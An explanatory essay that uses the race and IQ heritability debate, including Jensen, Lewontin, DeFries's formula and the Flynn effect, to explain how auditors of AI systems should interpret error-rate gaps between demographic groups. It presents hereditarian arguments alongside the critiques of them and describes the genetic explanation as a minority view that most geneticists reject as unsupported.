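# Group Gaps and Intrinsic Causes: What the Debate over Race and IQ Teaches Auditors of AI Systems

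## What does it mean to call a group difference intrinsic?

A group gap is a difference between demographic groups in an average score or an error rate. For example, Black Americans have typically averaged about 15 points below white Americans on intelligence tests, according to *Intelligence* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1995), the report of an American Psychological Association task force. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that five commercial speech recognition systems, which turn speech into text, made far more mistakes with Black speakers than with white speakers.

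With both gaps, people are tempted to infer that because the groups differ on a measure, they differ in themselves. That conclusion asserts an intrinsic cause, one that lies in the group's members rather than in their surroundings, the measurement or the AI system. The inference assumes both that the difference in scores reflects a difference in the trait the scores stand for, and that the difference in the trait has a source inside the people.

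A badly designed test can produce a score gap between groups of equal ability. A real gap in ability can also have an external cause, such as lead poisoning. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched to a corrosive water supply that drew lead out of old pipes. Harden (2021), in *Socially Valued, Not Inherently Valuable*, recounts that the share of children with elevated blood lead nearly tripled, to over 10 percent, in the worst areas, which had the highest concentration of Black children. Because lead lowers IQ, an accurate test could detect a real difference between Flint's children and others that was present in their brains but caused by contaminated water.

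### What an IQ score records

By convention, test makers convert raw results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. About 95 percent of people score within two standard deviations of the mean, between 70 and 130. An IQ score therefore shows how a person scored relative to other people. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean and higher than the scores of roughly 84 percent of the population.

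A 15-point gap between groups is one standard deviation, which is a large difference between averages but still leaves a great deal of overlap in scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the usual spread, about 16 percent of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's mean. A person picked at random from the lower-scoring group will outscore a person picked at random from the other group about 24 percent of the time. This is why the task force warned that "Group means have no direct implications for individuals".

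### The debate over race and IQ

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first practical intelligence test in France between 1905 and 1908, to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. They asked an eight-year-old, for example, to count money, name four colors, count backward and take dictation. Harden credits them with two innovations. They gave every child the same tasks, and they tested enough children to compare any one child with the average for that age. The comparison can show that a child is behind, but not why. Binet warned against treating the results as a measure of innate intelligence.

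The American psychologist Henry Goddard, who brought the test to the United States in 1908, had no such reservations. His 1914 book on "feeble-mindedness" described low scorers as "a more primitive form of humanity". Harden quotes the historian Nathaniel Comfort, who writes that IQ became "a measure not of what you do, but of who you are". During the First World War, Robert Yerkes led the team that adapted the tests for the US Army. He later claimed that they measured native ability, and used the lower scores of immigrants from southern and eastern Europe to argue that immigration from those regions could lower the nation's intelligence. Psychologists began to question these racial readings in the 1920s. By the mid-1940s most of them favored an environmental explanation, which attributes a gap to living conditions, schooling, treatment or other non-genetic causes.

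The hereditarian view holds that genetic differences explain part of the average IQ gap between racial groups. It returned to wide attention in 1969, when the Berkeley psychologist Arthur Jensen published a long article in the *Harvard Educational Review* on why programs to raise children's IQ had achieved so little. Jensen based his argument partly on the large share of IQ variation among individuals that seemed to be associated with genetic differences. Dissent's *Race and IQ* quotes him calling it "a not unreasonable hypothesis that genetic factors are strongly implicated" in the Black–white gap.

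Readers have disagreed about how much Jensen claimed. *The Meaning of Dr. Jensen's Study of IQ Disparities* (The Washington Post, 1969) called the article "a thoughtful review" and complained that popular commentary had seized on a few incautious remarks. Jensen (1978) later protested that race took up less than a tenth of the article, which had only called the cause of the gap "scientifically an open question". Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, attribute to it the much stronger thesis that the genetic contribution to intelligence made it impossible for society to reduce the gap. The sentence quoted earlier falls between these accounts. It offers a hypothesis, as Jensen remembered, but one that gives genes a strong role.

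Surveys of experts did little to settle the matter. In the 1980s Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman asked academics about the gap, and 45 percent attributed it to both genes and environment, while only 1 percent attributed it entirely to genes. Most of the rest chose a purely environmental cause, found the evidence insufficient or declined to answer. In *The Cofnas Manifesto*, the behavior geneticist Turkheimer (2026) considers the questionnaire flawed and the sample unrepresentative. Turkheimer also pointed out in a 1990 review of the survey that seventy-five years earlier, testing experts might well have agreed that southern European immigrants were intellectually inferior.

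*The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, reopened the argument in 1994. The New Republic published an excerpt from the book as *Race, Genes and I.Q* (1994) and, because many of its staff objected, ran articles condemning it alongside. In the text available as Contemporary Thinkers' *Genes, Race, and IQ*, Herrnstein and Murray conceded that all the evidence was indirect, and that a trait's heritability among individuals does not make ethnic differences heritable. They still found it "improbable to us — though possible — that genes have no role whatsoever", and said they were "resolutely agnostic" about the mix of genetic and environmental causes.

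The American Psychological Association formed its task force in response to the uproar, and all eleven members endorsed the report. They concluded that obvious biases in the tests did not cause the gap, and that differences in income and social class alone did not explain it. Explanations based on culture and the caste-like position of Black Americans had little direct support, and a genetic explanation had none. Neisser and the other members wrote that "no one knows what causes this differential".

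Most scientists in the field now go further than that. Lala and Feldman write that no scientific evidence supports substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races, and that differences in schooling, health, nutrition and family circumstances most plausibly explain the gap. The hereditarian view still has advocates, including the writer Richard Hanania, who recently argued that race science has been proved right and that most serious scientists privately know it. Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, replied that Hanania offers no real evidence for this.

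Advocates have also begun to cite ancient DNA. In April 2026 a Harvard team under Ali Akbari and David Reich reported in *Nature* that, over the past ten thousand years, combinations of genetic variants that predict cognitive test performance in living people became more common in West Eurasia. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) recounts how the finding entered the dispute. All 15,836 people in the analysis lived in West Eurasia, so the study measured change over time within one region and did not compare races.

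### Measuring an AI system group by group

Developers often grade an AI system with a single figure, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test set. Disaggregated evaluation means measuring the system's performance separately for each group. Barocas and colleagues show why this is needed with a test set of 100 examples, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every group A example right and every group B example wrong scores 90 percent overall, although it is useless to everyone in group B. The US Food and Drug Administration requires the same kind of breakdown by race, gender and age in clinical trials.

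The breakdown needs a measure of error, and accuracy alone hides which mistakes a system makes. Many systems compute a score for each case and answer "yes" when the score reaches a threshold. A face-verification system, for instance, scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match above a certain value. If it matches photographs of two different people, it has made a false positive. If it fails to match two photographs of the same person, it has made a false negative. The two rates have different denominators:

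- false positive rate = false positives ÷ all cases where the right answer is "no"
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ all cases where the right answer is "yes"

Medical researchers often report sensitivity, which is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

Lowering the threshold produces more "yes" answers, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. A single threshold for everyone can therefore hurt a group on one measure and favor it on the other. Suppose a system tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of photographs from group B, whether or not they show the same person. Members of group B will then unlock their own phones more easily, and strangers from group B will also unlock those phones more easily.

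The choice of measure also affects how big a gap looks. Suppose a system misses 2 percent of true matches in one group and 6 percent in another. Its success rates, 98 and 94 percent, look close, but its false negative rate is three times as high for the second group.

Speech recognition needs a different measure, the word error rate, because its output is a string of words. An evaluator compares the system's transcript with a correct one, adds up the wrong, missing and extra words, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says twenty words and the system gets two wrong, drops one and inserts one, the rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percent.

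These rates alone don't show why the groups differ. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluations that aim to show a gap exists from evaluations that look for its causes. They regard most of the well-known ones as exploratory, because many other factors can vary with group membership. For example, a face-recognition system that handles certain hairstyles badly will do worse for the gender that wears them more often. An evaluator who compares only men and women will find the gap without learning that hairstyles caused it.

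Evaluators of AI systems tend to make the opposite inference from the one in the IQ debate. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, observe that researchers commonly take a performance difference between groups as evidence of unfairness, and so look for the fault in the system. This inference can also mislead. Pfohl and colleagues show that even a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow will generally have different error rates for groups whose circumstances differ.

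### Three things "intrinsic" can mean for an AI system

An IQ gap is a difference in how people performed on a test, whereas an AI performance gap is a difference in a machine's errors about people. When a speech recognizer writes the wrong word, the machine has failed at the task, and the speaker was not taking a test. The IQ debate is about the cause of a real difference in what people did, but a gap in AI error rates does not establish that people did anything differently.

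Some AI systems do give people scores, and people may draw the older inference directly from a gap in those scores. Barocas and colleagues cite software that assigned risk scores to patients to pick candidates for extra care. Black and white patients in comparable health received different scores, so it would have been wrong to read the scores as a record of the patients' health. The software also selected the two groups at very different rates.

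When an AI system's results are worse for one group, calling the gap intrinsic can mean that the people in that group are less capable, that their inputs are harder for any system, or that this particular system lacks the ability to handle their inputs.

For much of what AI systems do, it makes no sense to explain a group gap by claiming that one group is less capable. When a face recognition system fails to match someone's face, the failure doesn't reflect that person's ability. For speech recognition, the claim would have to be that some people speak less intelligibly, but then listeners who grew up with the same dialect would also struggle to understand them. The claim becomes a serious possibility only when a system judges something people did, such as an exam answer. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a system for group gaps, then faces the same questions as a psychologist studying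 a gap in test scores.

A more common possibility is that one group's inputs are harder. Poor lighting degrades face detection more for people with darker skin, as Barocas and colleagues note, and no software can recover detail that the camera failed to capture. Pfohl and colleagues make this idea exact with an ideal model that returns the true probability of the outcome given the inputs. If even that model errs more often for one group, better training on the same inputs will not remove the gap, but different inputs might. A brighter lamp or a better camera changes the input without changing the person's skin, so "intrinsic to the group" describes the difficulty poorly. The failure of several existing systems also does not prove that every system must fail, since their developers may have trained them on similar data.

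If the system is at fault, the cause is its training data, design or threshold. An auditor can support this explanation by finding another system, or a retrained version of the same one, that does better on the same inputs. After Gender Shades found that three commercial gender classifiers erred most often on darker-skinned women, the companies that made them worked to reduce the disparities. If the women's faces had been the cause, changing the software could not have helped.

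Of these three claims, only the one about people's own capability has the same form as the hereditarian view. Jensen's case for that view began with heritability, a statistic about variation within a single population.

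## Does heritability within groups explain a gap between groups?

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, within one population in its actual conditions, that goes with genetic variation. Statisticians usually measure variation by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. If genetic differences among people account for 135 of that 225, heritability is 135 ÷ 225, or 60 percent.

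A heritability figure describes differences among people, so it doesn't apply to one person's score. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, reports that Charles Murray got this wrong in a CNN interview when he said 60 percent heritability meant "60 percent of the IQ in any given person". *The Bell Curve* itself does not make that mistake.

### Heritable traits and genetically determined traits

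Block, a philosopher, distinguishes heritability from the everyday idea that a trait is "in the genes". He calls a trait genetically determined if genes cause it and it develops in any normal environment, as with the number of toes on a human foot. Yet the heritability of toe number is almost certainly very low, because genes cause few of the differences in how many toes people have. Most people with an unusual number lost toes in accidents or had problems before birth, such as exposure to the drug thalidomide.

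Wearing earrings is the opposite case. When only women wore them, differences in earring wearing matched the chromosomal difference between women (XX) and men (XY). Heritability was therefore high, although custom was the cause and no gene codes for earrings. Once men began to wear them too, heritability fell, though no one's genes had changed.

Block argues that IQ, like wearing earrings, is heritable without being genetically determined, because ordinary differences in conditions can change it a great deal.

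Researchers often estimate the heritability of IQ from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins normally share half. Jensen (1975), in *The Meaning of Heritability in the Behavioral Sciences*, gave a common formula, which doubles the difference between the IQ correlations for identical and fraternal twins. With his average correlations of 0.90 and 0.55, heritability comes to 2 × (0.90 − 0.55), or 0.70. The formula assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than those of fraternal twins in ways that affect IQ. Jensen thought any such difference too small to explain the result.

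Heritability estimates also depend on whom researchers study. For IQ, Block cites figures of under 20 percent in infancy, about 30 percent in childhood and 50 percent in adolescence, and a Swedish study that found 80 percent by age 50. One possible reason is that adults in an industrial country live in more similar surroundings than children in different homes. When environmental variation shrinks, genetic variation makes up a larger share of the total. Jensen warned that high heritability does not make a trait unchangeable. It can mean that conditions barely affect the trait, or that they affect it strongly but vary little in the population studied.

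Some effects that researchers count as genetic work through other people's behavior. Block borrows an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society regularly beats red-haired children over the head and treats all other children well. Red-haired identical twins would share low IQs whatever family raised them, so the beatings would raise the heritability that a twin study finds. Block calls this indirect heritability. Nobody knows how much of the measured heritability of IQ is indirect, because nobody knows much about how genes and environments affect IQ.

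### Lewontin's two batches of seed

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin answered Jensen with a thought experiment. In Block's telling, you buy a bag of genetically varied seed corn and plant one handful under uniform light in a good nutrient solution. The plants differ in height, and because their conditions are identical, all of that variation is genetic, so heritability is 100 percent. You then plant a second handful from the same bag under the same light, but in a poor solution. Heritability is again 100 percent, but the whole batch is stunted. Since both handfuls came from one bag, they have no average genetic difference, and the gap between them is entirely environmental.

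Lewontin concluded that the heritability of a trait within two populations has "no logical or empirical relation" to the genetic basis of the difference between them. This conclusion doesn't require IQ to have low heritability, and a letter in The Harvard Crimson's *The Mail* (1973) quotes him accepting a figure between 0.6 and 0.8. Block adds that the shorter group could even have the genetic advantage, since the stunted corn could have been genetically taller than the other batch and still grown shorter in the poor solution.

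### Jensen's two-step argument

Jensen replied that he had never inferred the cause of the gap from heritability alone. According to Coe's summary in *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*, he called the argument Lewontin attacked a straw man and said that Lewontin had shown only what is possible, when the real question was what is probable.

Sesardic (2000), in *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science*, defends Jensen on this point. A hereditarian might claim that high heritability within groups proves a genetic contribution to the gap, makes one probable by itself, or makes one probable only when combined with other evidence. Lewontin's seed example refutes the first claim. Sesardic argues that Jensen made only the third, and quotes Jensen's 1969 article, in which he appealed to "various lines of evidence, no one of which is definitive alone". Sesardic also cites James Flynn, a leading defender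 of environmental explanations, who agreed that Jensen had not inferred a genetic contribution from heritability within groups alone.

Sesardic reconstructs Jensen's argument in two steps. The first is that IQ is highly heritable among both white and Black Americans, so environmental differences within each group have fairly small effects on scores. If the same kinds of differences caused the whole 15-point gap, the two groups' environments would have to differ enormously. In the second step, Jensen argued from surveys and experiments that differences of that size do not exist, and concluded that genes probably account for part of the gap.

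The size of the required difference follows from the definition of heritability. If heritability is *h*, the environmental part of the variance is (1 − *h*) × 225, and its standard deviation is 15 × √(1 − *h*) IQ points. That is how many points a person gains or loses when conditions improve or worsen by one standard deviation. Dividing the gap by it gives the difference in conditions that would explain the whole gap:

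required difference = 15 ÷ (15 × √(1 − *h*)) = 1 ÷ √(1 − *h*)

At a heritability of 60 percent, one standard deviation in conditions corresponds to about 9.5 points, so the groups' average conditions must differ by 1.58 standard deviations for conditions alone to explain the gap. At 80 percent, it corresponds to 6.7 points, and the required difference is 2.24. By the same arithmetic, a purely genetic explanation needs a genetic difference of 1 ÷ √*h* standard deviations, where *h* is the heritability.

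| Heritability within groups | Value of one standard deviation of conditions | Environmental difference needed if genes play no part | Genetic difference needed if conditions play no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5 points | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 10.6 points | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 9.5 points | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 6.7 points | 2.24 | 1.12 |

Herrnstein and Murray wrote that in the 60 percent case, the average Black American would have to live in conditions at the sixth percentile for white Americans. They found this implausible because measures such as parents' income and school quality show no gap that large.

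Jensen pointed out that when heritability is above one half, a purely environmental explanation must assume a larger environmental difference than the genetic difference a purely genetic explanation must assume. Below one half, the comparison reverses, so the argument depends on how high heritability is. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, notes that Jensen reached 0.8 by correcting scores for the unreliability of the tests. Estimates from DNA are almost always much lower, and recent within-family estimates average about 0.3 across many traits. The Infinitesimal's *No, intelligence is not like height* gives one reason the estimates differ. DNA studies of unrelated people also pick up cultural influences from parents and earlier generations, whereas family studies can isolate the genetic influences acting within individuals. If the figure for IQ is near 0.3, an environmental explanation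 needs an environmental difference of 1.2 standard deviations, about half of what Jensen's 0.8 implies.

### The search for an X-factor

This arithmetic does not apply to an environmental cause that affects everyone in one group equally and nobody in the other, like the poor nutrient solution in Lewontin's example. Jensen called such a cause an X-factor. Because it adds nothing to the variation within either group, it can produce a gap of any size, however high heritability is within the groups.

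Real candidates are hard to find. Income and schooling vary widely among both Black and white Americans, so neither qualifies. Flynn rejected discrimination as a candidate, even though it is aimed at Black people as a group, writing that racism "is not some magic force that operates without a chain of causality". It harms people through effects such as poverty and lost confidence. Those effects vary within both groups, so an explanation that relies on them again requires the very large difference in conditions.

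Flynn thought Jensen had beaten most of the critics who offered specific environmental explanations, and called the result "something of a massacre". Sesardic takes no position on whether better explanations could succeed.

Flynn's objection is strong against anyone who cites racism without explaining further, but weaker if racism changes how much an ordinary advantage helps. Block draws on the anthropologist John Ogbu, who studied minorities whom the surrounding society treats as a lower caste. Block argues that middle-class status may not bring members of such minorities the same conditions it brings others. Two families with equal incomes could then differ in conditions that affect IQ, and a study that compared only incomes would miss the difference.

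### Weak points in the second step

The required difference of 1.58 standard deviations is in all the conditions that affect IQ, weighted by how much they affect it, and nobody has measured that directly. Jensen himself wrote that the environmental variance in these calculations is only what remains after subtracting the genetic part, and that one cannot assume it reflects socioeconomic status. So a smaller gap in income or school quality does not show that the gap in relevant conditions is smaller. Herrnstein and Murray conceded that the environmental influences on IQ are "mostly unknown at present". Block also notes that, by the same arithmetic, the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores from one generation to the next, implies even larger environmental differences.

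*Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups* (Schraiber and Edge, 2024) retells a second story of Lewontin's about seeds that makes the same point. A chemist surveys the soils of the tall and the stunted plants and finds a large difference in nitrate. Correcting it closes only part of the gap, so the researchers conclude that the rest is genetic, when it is actually caused by a much subtler shortage of zinc. Lewontin took the idea from the history of botany, where scientists were slow to discover that plants need trace minerals because ordinary laboratory glassware leached enough of them to keep plants healthy. Jensen's method of ruling out environmental causes one by one has the same weakness, since it can rule out only the causes someone has thought to test.

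The arithmetic also assumes that a change in conditions adds or subtracts the same number of points for everyone. Taylor (1997), in *How heritability can mislead*, drops that assumption in two invented worlds. Each has four genetic varieties and four environments, and Taylor gives every combination a score. In both worlds, observers see only varieties 1 and 2 in environments A and B, and varieties 3 and 4 in environments C and D. They see the same numbers in both: a gap equivalent to 15 IQ points, and a heritability of 74 percent within each group. The worlds differ only in the combinations that observers don't see. In one, moving all four varieties from A and B to C and D lowers their average by nearly the whole gap. In the other, the move does not change the average, and the difference between the two pairs of varieties accounts for the entire gap.

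Taylor's example shows that an X-factor is not the only alternative to genes, but it relies on extreme effects. In the first world, moving from environment A to environment C lowers variety 1 by the equivalent of 55 IQ points and raises variety 3 by about 21. Nobody has shown that conditions affect people's IQ so unevenly, so the example establishes only that such a case is possible.

Another reason Jensen thought a genetic difference probable was his view that populations of a species usually differ genetically in traits that are highly heritable within them. He gave the example of two African peoples, one very short and the other very tall. Few people doubt that this difference is largely genetic, he wrote, although he knew of no evidence for it beyond the size of the gap and the heritability of height.

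Block replies with the example of height, which is partly heritable and partly environmental in both men and women. Someone who knew only this and that women are shorter, and guessed that both genes and environment put women at a disadvantage, would wrongly conclude that women grow up in conditions that stunt them. Examining those conditions would correct the mistake. Block argues that researchers know Black Americans live in worse conditions but cannot yet say by how many points those conditions lower IQ scores.

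### DeFries's formula

In 1972 the behavior geneticist John DeFries published a formula that appeared to connect the two kinds of heritability. It concerns between-group heritability, a ratio meant to show how much of the difference between group averages is genetic. The animal breeder Jay Lush had developed that ratio to compare families of livestock, whose environments breeders could largely control. DeFries's formula reads:

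between-group heritability ≈ within-group heritability × ((1 − *t*) × *r*) ÷ ((1 − *r*) × *t*)

Here *t* is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between the groups, and *r* is the share of the genetic variation for the trait that lies between them. Jensen calculated *t* for the IQ gap. If two groups of equal size have averages 15 points apart, each average is 7.5 points from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 7.5², or 56.25. The variance within groups is 225, so *t* is 56.25 ÷ (56.25 + 225), or 0.20.

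The formula's result depends on *r*, which nobody knows. With a within-group heritability of 60 percent, the formula gives a between-group heritability of about 0.02 if *r* is 0.01, and 0.6 if *r* is 0.20. To choose between these values, a researcher would already have to know how much the groups differ genetically. Jensen saw this problem. He called the formula "useless empirically" and concluded that trying to infer the heritability of the gap from heritability within groups was "a blind alley".

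Others have made more of it. Schraiber and Edge quote the psychologist Russell Warne, who wrote in 2021 that the equation's mere existence proved Lewontin wrong. But the within-group figure appears in the formula only to cancel out again. Each part of the formula is a ratio of variances:

- within-group heritability = genetic variance within groups ÷ score variance within groups
- *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) = genetic variance between groups ÷ genetic variance within groups
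- (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* = score variance within groups ÷ score variance between groups

Multiplying these cancels both within-group variances and leaves the genetic variance between groups divided by the score variance between groups, which is the definition of between-group heritability.

Suppose, for example, that the groups differ genetically by 7.5 points. If heritability within groups is 60 percent, *r* is about 0.094 and the formula gives 0.25. If heritability within groups is 80 percent, *r* is about 0.072 and the formula still gives 0.25, because the lower *r* cancels the higher heritability.

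Schraiber and Edge compare this to the textbook identity that expresses the variance of a random quantity in terms of its mean. The identity is true, but the mean gives you no information about the variance without further assumptions. Roseman and Bird (2023) similarly conclude in *Between-group heritability and the status of hereditarianism as an evolutionary science* that the formula, as hereditarians use it, has no evolutionary content.

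### Why the ratio cannot show which group has the genetic advantage

For two groups, Schraiber and Edge reduce between-group heritability to two quantities. Let *G* be the difference between the groups' average genetic contributions to the trait, and *E* the difference between their average environmental contributions. Count both as positive when they favor the higher-scoring group, so that *G* + *E* is the observed gap. Then:

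between-group heritability = *G*² ÷ (*G* + *E*)²

This expression does not include heritability within the groups. Schraiber and Edge conclude that even if we knew that heritability perfectly, we could not infer anything about the genetic difference between groups without further information or assumptions.

Squaring *G* also removes its sign. Suppose someone has somehow established a between-group heritability of 0.25 for a 15-point gap. Then *G*² is 0.25 × 225, or 56.25, and *G* is either +7.5 or −7.5, which fit the data equally well. If *G* is +7.5, genes give the higher-scoring group a 7.5-point advantage and conditions account for the other 7.5 points. If *G* is −7.5, genes give the lower-scoring group a 7.5-point advantage, and conditions put it at a 22.5-point disadvantage.

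| Genetic difference *G* | Environmental difference *E* | Observed gap | Between-group heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| +7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 0.25 |
| −7.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 0.25 |
| +15 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| −15 | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| −30 | 45 | 15 | 4 |

Despite its name, between-group heritability is not the share of the gap that genes account for, as the table shows. The ratio is a quarter when genes account for half the gap, and it can exceed 1 when genes and conditions have opposite effects on the gap.

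Block had made the point about direction in words in 1995. He noticed that both sides in the argument over *The Bell Curve* were asking how much of the gap was genetic, on a scale from none to all. That scale leaves out the possibility that Black Americans have a genetic advantage that worse conditions more than cancel. Block argued that once we consider this possibility, which he did not say was likely, a genetic difference of zero no longer looks like the extreme position.

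Schraiber and Edge also showed by simulation how the same observed gap can arise with genetic differences in opposite directions. They let a population evolve under selection that favored a particular value of a trait, then split it in two and changed both the environment and the favored value in one branch. In some runs, the new environment raised the trait by 4 units while the favored value rose by only 1, so selection lowered the genetic contribution by about 3 units. In other runs, the environment lowered the trait by 2 units, and selection raised the genetic contribution by about 3. Both sets of runs ended with the same observed difference of 1 unit, a between-group heritability of about 9 and the same long-run heritability within groups. But the branch with the higher trait value had the lower genetic contribution in the first set and the higher in the second.

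### What remains of Jensen's argument

The result undercuts Jensen's 1970 claim that a genetic difference between two groups becomes more probable as heritability within each of them rises. That inference needs a premise besides heritability, such as his generalization that populations of a species usually differ genetically in heritable traits. Even if that generalization were granted, it would show only that *G* is probably not zero. To conclude that the lower-scoring group has a genetic disadvantage, Jensen also needed to claim that genetic and observed differences rarely run in opposite directions. He asserted this in 1975, but the simulations show how selection can produce differences that do run in opposite directions.

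The arithmetic of the required difference still holds. If conditions of the kind that vary within groups cause the whole gap, and their effects add up in the same way for everyone, the groups' conditions must differ by 1 ÷ √(1 − *h*) standard deviations. Fuerst and Warne make this point in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, a short reply to Schraiber and Edge that PNAS declined to publish. They argue that heritability within groups is informative if we assume "common causation", which means that everything producing the difference between groups also produces differences within them.

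They are right that the assumption matters. If it held and heritability were 100 percent, conditions could explain none of the gap. But the assumption rules out X-factors, and Jensen's opponents doubt that they can be ruled out. Fuerst and Warne call the assumption empirically testable, but their comment offers no test of it for IQ. The comment also doesn't help with DeFries's formula, which still needs a value for *r*. So the case for a genetic contribution rests on the second step, the evidence about people's conditions and how those conditions affect IQ.

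The best evidence would come from a common garden experiment, which raises different groups in the same conditions so that any remaining differences cannot come from the conditions. Biologists do this with plants and animals, but nobody can do it with people. Studies of people with mixed ancestry cannot rule out the effect of conditions either, because ancestry can also be correlated with differences in conditions, as Schraiber and Edge show.

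Even a common garden experiment shows only how groups differ in the environment it uses. Schraiber and Edge give the example of diabetes, which a 1986 study found to be more common among people with more Native American ancestry. Earlier surveys had not found high rates among Native Americans before the Second World War. A genetic susceptibility may therefore have become harmful only after living conditions changed.

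Researchers can also look for specific causes of a gap and how they work, instead of dividing the whole gap into a genetic and an environmental share. In dogs, a variant of the gene IGF-1 is associated with body size across many breeds and environments and plausibly acts on growth, so it probably explains part of the difference in size between breeds. Among people, exposure to air pollution can cause asthma and differs by race and income, so it plausibly contributes to differences in health.

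Heritability within groups also cannot show that a gap between them is purely environmental. Lewontin's two handfuls of seed had no average genetic difference because he specified that they came from one bag. Within-group heritability of 60 percent is compatible with a *G* of 0, +15 or −7.5, so it cannot show whether human groups also have no average genetic difference. Anyone who cites the seeds as proof that the IQ gap is environmental makes the mistake that Lewontin accused Jensen of making.

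Low heritability within groups would not prove that a gap between them is environmental either. Imagine two inbred lines of corn, each genetically uniform, scattered across the same field of uneven soil. All the variation in height within each line comes from the soil, so heritability within each is zero. If one line is still taller on average, the difference between them is genetic. Recent DNA studies have produced lower estimates of IQ's heritability. These estimates weaken Jensen's argument, because a smaller difference in conditions would be enough to explain the gap, but they do not show that *G* is zero.

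Block concluded that nobody should infer anything about the probability of a genetic advantage or disadvantage for Black Americans. Finding one environmental cause does not change that. If lead exposure, for example, accounted for 5 points of a 15-point gap, the remaining genetic and environmental differences would have to add up to 10 points, and either could be negative.

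## What does the evidence on the Black–white IQ gap support?

Nobody can measure the genetic difference *G* and the environmental difference *E* separately, so researchers look for situations in which one should change while the other stays fixed. They have studied the rise in average scores from one generation to the next, Black children adopted by white families, and African Americans with different proportions of African ancestry. In each case the two sides disagree about whether the other difference stayed fixed.

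The genetic explanation is a minority position, and most geneticists reject it as unsupported. Its defenders argue that the evidence is cumulative, and Connor, in *Facing the Facts About Test Score Gaps*, lists seven pieces of it. According to Connor, the gap has outlasted sixty years of policies meant to close it, populations of mostly African descent also score lower in other countries, and the gap is larger on tests that depend more on general intelligence. Connor adds that the environment siblings share explains little of the variation in IQ, that African ancestry is associated with lower scores, that average brain size differs with ancestry, and that genetic variants linked to intelligence became more common in Europe over the past ten thousand years. Connor grants that opponents have an answer to each point, but argues that a theory needing seven separate answers is no longer credible.

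That argument works only if the seven points are independent. If bad conditions lower general ability, that one cause would explain several of the points. The gap would last as long as the conditions do, appear most clearly on the tests that measure general ability best, and follow ancestry wherever the conditions do.

Some of the items are also weak on their own. Connor cites World Bank test scores that average 366 in 36 sub-Saharan African countries and 487 in 41 European ones, and infers that American slavery and segregation cannot be the whole explanation. But these countries differ greatly in wealth and schooling, and Connor agrees that conditions surely explain a substantial part of the difference. Large gaps also appear where ancestry hardly differs. *Race, Genes, Evolution, and IQ* (2025), a review that argues for environmental causes, reports that West Germans scored 6 points higher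 than East Germans after reunification. Connor also cites a 6 percent difference in average cranial volume between people of African and European ancestry, but men and women differ in average brain size without differing in average IQ.

### Rising scores

Publishers reset the average of an IQ test to 100 with each new edition, so researchers can see a rise in performance only by comparing people on the same test. Flynn did this in the 1980s and found large gains in many countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* puts the average gain at about three points a decade over the past century, and *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports gains of 7 or 8 points a decade in some countries. The average score of young Dutch men tested for military service rose 21 points between 1952 and 1982.

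A population's genes change far too little in thirty years to produce such a gain, so the difference between the two Dutch generations must be almost entirely environmental. By Jensen's arithmetic, with heritability at 80 percent, the environment would have to improve by more than three standard deviations to produce a 21-point gain. Explaining the Black–white gap by environment alone requires a difference of 2.24 standard deviations. Jensen thought a difference that large between two groups implausible, yet a larger one arose within a single country in one generation.

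Researchers still disagree about what caused the rise. Proposed causes include better schooling and nutrition, less lead in the blood, and greater familiarity with tests. The trend has reversed in several European countries. If the causes of a 21-point environmental change are this hard to identify, the failure to find enough environmental causes for the Black–white gap is weak evidence that such causes don't exist.

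Hereditarians reply that the rise in average scores over time and the gap are different phenomena. Rushton and Jensen (2006), in *The Totality of Available Evidence Shows the Race IQ Gap Still Remains*, cite studies of *g*, the general factor that statisticians derive from people's tendency to perform similarly across mental tests. The gap tends to be larger on subtests more closely tied to *g*, while the rise follows a different pattern. Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett (2017), in *There's still no good reason to believe black-white IQ differences are due...*, call this a side issue because environmental causes still changed average scores massively.

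The reply does limit what the rise can prove. The rise shows that conditions can produce a difference larger than 15 points, but not that the same conditions explain the gap between Black and white Americans who take the test in the same year.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Before releasing a test, publishers give it to a sample chosen to match the national population. In *Black Americans Reduce the Racial IQ Gap* (2006), Dickens and Flynn compared Black and white scores in nine such samples, drawn from successive editions of four tests: the Wechsler tests for children and for adults, the Stanford-Binet, and the US military's qualification test. With the white average set at 100 in each sample, the scores of Black Americans under 25 rose on every test, by an estimated 0.184 points a year. That adds up to 5.5 points from 1972 to 2002, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

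Dickens and Flynn checked whether changes in who counted as Black could explain the gain. The share of Black children with one white parent had risen by about 3.5 percentage points. If those children scored halfway between the two averages, 7.5 points above the Black average, the change would add only 0.035 × 7.5, or about 0.26 points. They also checked whether the later sample for the military test had missed low-scoring people. That would have produced the largest gains at the bottom, but the gains were similar across most of the range.

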